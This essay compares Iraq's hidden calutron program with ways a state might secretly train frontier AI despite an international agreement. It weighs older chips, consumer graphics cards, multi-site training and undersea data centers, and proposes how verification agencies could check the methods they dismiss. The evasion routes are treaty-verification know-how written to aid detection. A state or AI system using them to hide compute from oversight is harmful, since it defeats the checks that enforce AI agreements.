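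They may be right, since such a project would need a great many cards and people to maintain them. But they support the point with only one sentence and no calculation. Intelligence agencies were just as confident that they would notice an EMIS program at an early stage.

Scher and Thiergart borrow their definition of an AI chip from American export controls, which are based on a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether the seller markets it for data centers. The last test has the same weakness as the old phrase "especially designed or prepared", which let Iraq buy plain iron. A card marketed for games is still the same hardware when someone installs it in a warehouse. The American government has already had to revise its criteria once because chips and their uses kept changing.

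### Training spread over several sites

Researchers take training a model across several sites more seriously than the other possibilities. This used to seem unworkable because the chips in a training run constantly exchange data, and connections between buildings are much slower than connections within a building. Newer methods need far less communication.

According to Rahman, training across many small sites is feasible, though in one case it costs about three times as much as training at a single site. Rahman also says that chip tracking combined with whistleblower programs, inspections and ordinary intelligence work would make such training possible to monitor again. The cost estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates from small experiments to much larger scales. The largest published run with these methods used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly a two-hundredth of the run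 in the example above. Rahman acknowledges that the numbers become very uncertain beyond 10²⁶ operations.

A penalty of that size would rule the method out for most companies, but Scher and Thiergart think a state that wanted to break an agreement would accept the extra cost. They calculate that a site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and consider this too little to be a useful clue.

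The method is also starting to seem more practical. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that companies have already combined several data centers to train frontier models, though these were large sites with excellent connections. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), most proposals for monitoring and enforcement still assume that training happens in a few identifiable data centers. The same paper warns that if training over slower connections keeps improving, the largest runs could become harder to detect physically within a decade.

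Inefficiency again leaves more evidence to find, but satellites are the wrong tool for finding it. A project that spends three times as much, mostly on chips, has to obtain roughly three times as many without anyone noticing, which is why Rahman considers chip registries especially effective here. Iraq's choice of calutrons had a comparable effect. Iraq did not have to buy export-controlled parts for its main plant, but it needed enormous halls and a huge electricity supply. Searchers who know about a wasteful method can therefore work out where the waste would appear and look there.

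### Data centers under the sea

Underwater data centers are the most exotic of the four. Microsoft kept a capsule of 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and the Chinese company Highlander runs commercial underwater data centers off Hainan.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* asks whether a state could use underwater data centers for a training run on the scale of 100,000 H100s, which would draw about 150 MW. Power and cooling are manageable, since submarine cables routinely carry more than that and seawater is a good coolant. The main obstacle is repairs. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, the 29,000 H100s in the example above would have about 14 a day. On land, a technician can often fix the fault by unplugging a part and plugging it back in.

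The study concludes that only a well-resourced state could overcome this, at great cost and with long delays, and only if it valued secrecy over efficiency. A working site would be hard to find, but building and servicing one would be conspicuous because few shipyards can make the pressure vessels and only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables. The study considers underground sites and buildings that look like ordinary industry more likely choices.

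That ranking seems sensible, and it suggests that a warehouse full of A100s is a closer analogy to the calutrons at Tarmiya than a capsule on the seabed is. Analysts missed the calutron, which was an old and dull method. The capsule is more like laser enrichment, which was new and interesting and which analysts did watch for.

### How much computing a frontier model needs

Estimates of the size of a secret AI project depend on how much computing power the best models need. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high.

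This matters for the law as well as for searches. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵. A 100-day run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 2,900 H100s and less than 4 MW.

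Kaplan's article is part of an argument with OpenAI about how to measure progress, and showing that computing power is a poor guide to ability helps his case. But Anthropic knows its own figures, and the stricter limit it wants would cover more of its own models. The statement covers only most of the released models, so the largest ones may have used more computing power.

On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computing power. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of this kind, replied that Anthropic's biggest models could still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations. But Nesov also cut an earlier guess about the Claude Opus 4 models from about 50,000 H100s' worth of computing to about 25,000. At 1.3 kW per H100, the hypothetical site's power falls from 65 MW to about 33 MW. Satellites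 could find a site of either size, so the mistake would not have ruined a search in this case. Two more halvings would bring the site below 10 MW.

A wrong expectation about size can falsely reassure searchers, as with Tarmiya's electricity. A searcher who thinks a frontier model needs a 100 MW data center can check every data center of that size, find nothing wrong and conclude that there is no secret project.

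A project involves more than a single run, though. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for producing training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. A secret project trying to invent its own methods would probably need much more than 38 MW, while one that could copy published methods would need less. This is a problem for a proposal called Plan A, which backslashN describes as making new algorithms public on the assumption that every cluster big enough to use them is monitored. If some unmonitored clusters are big enough, publishing the algorithms would help a secret project.

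### Where the comparison with Iraq fails

The comparison between Iraq's program and hidden AI computing is strongest on motives. Iraq accepted high costs to use a method whose parts it could buy without attracting attention, and a state breaking an AI agreement might do the same. The comparison also holds for experts' habits, since specialists in both fields naturally judge a method by what it would cost someone with nothing to hide.

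The comparison with Iraq is much weaker for supplies. Iraq could buy iron and copper from ordinary metal companies and copy the power supplies it was afraid to order in bulk, but no state workshop can copy an H100. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because of the size and complexity it would need. They expect this to hold for some years, and even a smaller factory would be easier to find than the data centers it supplied. Chip tracking therefore has an advantage that export officials lacked in the 1980s. The advantage is smaller for consumer cards, which also come from few makers but reach millions of buyers through ordinary shops, and against China, which makes its own AI chips.

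In other ways, AI is harder to police. Computing leaves nothing comparable to the uranium dust that inspectors found in Iraq. Once the owner has removed the chips, all that remains is an empty hall with a good power supply. The closest thing to a residue is the finished model, which outsiders can examine only if its owner releases it or uses it where they can see the results.

AI computing equipment is also easier to move than Iraq's separation equipment. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, so servers holding 29,000 H100s weigh less than 500 tonnes in total. Tarmiya's magnets needed about 10,000 tonnes of iron.

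Perhaps the most important difference is that a calutron can only separate isotopes, while a data center can switch to different work in minutes. Scher and Thiergart note that many AI chips are general processors that can train a model as well as run one. They suggest developing chips that can only run finished models, but think this would take at least two years and may be impossible. For now, a state could break an agreement at a known data center, so Baker and colleagues would have states verify how known sites are used too. Iraq's plutonium work at an inspected reactor posed the same problem on a tiny scale.

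Searchers also have less time to detect AI computing. Iraq worked on calutrons for nine years and never got its plant running properly, so searchers had many chances, whereas the run in the example lasts 100 days. A kilogram of uranium-235 also required the same number of ions in 1990 as in 1945, so an analyst could have used a 1960 calculation of a plant's size thirty years later, but a similar calculation for AI goes out of date within months.

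### Checking what searchers have dismissed

A search agency could begin by writing down the methods it is not looking for and why. Koopmanschap and Barten do this for consumer cards, and their stated exclusion is much easier to question than a silent one would be. An agency's list might begin like this:

| Method | Usual objection | Figure to recalculate | Innocent look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
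| Older AI chips | about twice the electricity | power needed for a banned run | ordinary data centers |
| Consumer graphics cards | poorly suited to large runs | number of cards for a banned run | game retailers, cryptocurrency mines |
| Several smaller sites | about three times the cost in one case | cost compared with a single site | company server rooms |
| Underwater sites | constant repairs | faults per day | wind farms, submarine cables |

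The objections listed against each enrichment method should be ones that would matter to a government trying to cheat. A market forecast can reasonably leave out a method that no company would use, but a government that puts secrecy first might still choose it. The list should also record how easily someone could get the parts, which would have moved calutrons near the top for Iraq.

The agency then has to recalculate the figures on fixed dates. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the computing needed for a given result halves about every four and a half months. The figures could be off by a factor of six by the time of an annual review, but only by about 1.6 with quarterly reviews. A surprise such as Kaplan's disclosure should prompt an extra review. It also helps to decide in advance how the agency will respond to a result. For example, once it calculates that a site could carry out a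 banned run on less than 10 MW, it should stop treating a satellite search that finds nothing as evidence that nobody is carrying one out.

People who have used the older methods can also help, as veterans of the Manhattan Project did with the photographs of Tarmiya. For AI, these would be engineers who trained large models on A100s and people who ran warehouses full of graphics cards for cryptocurrency. They know what these facilities look like, what breaks and what the owner has to keep buying. Most of them are still working, so consulting them would cost little. An agency could show them pictures of buildings its analysts cannot explain, ideally before telling them what it suspects.

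Searchers can also test their usual methods on real sites, such as Highlander's publicly known capsules off Hainan. If those methods would have missed the capsules, this would reveal a blind spot that testing on ordinary data centers could not.

Each addition to the search can produce more false alarms, and the agency should estimate how many beforehand. A test that wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, as in the earlier example, would produce about 17 to 66 false alarms among the world's 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. If the agency lowers its limit to 0.1 MW to catch small sites, it would have to test 10,000 to 30,000 data centers and would get 500 to 1,500 false alarms. These figures exclude other buildings with similar loads, which number in the millions in the United States alone.

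Inspectors working at the pace of the 2002–03 inspections in Iraq would need between eleven months and almost three years to check 500 to 1,500 flagged sites, but the AI run they were looking for would finish in 100 days. Adding small sites to a satellite search is therefore a poor use of inspectors unless another source, such as a gap in the chip records or an informant, has already narrowed the list. Checking large purchases of graphics cards might produce fewer false alarms, but nobody seems to have published an estimate.
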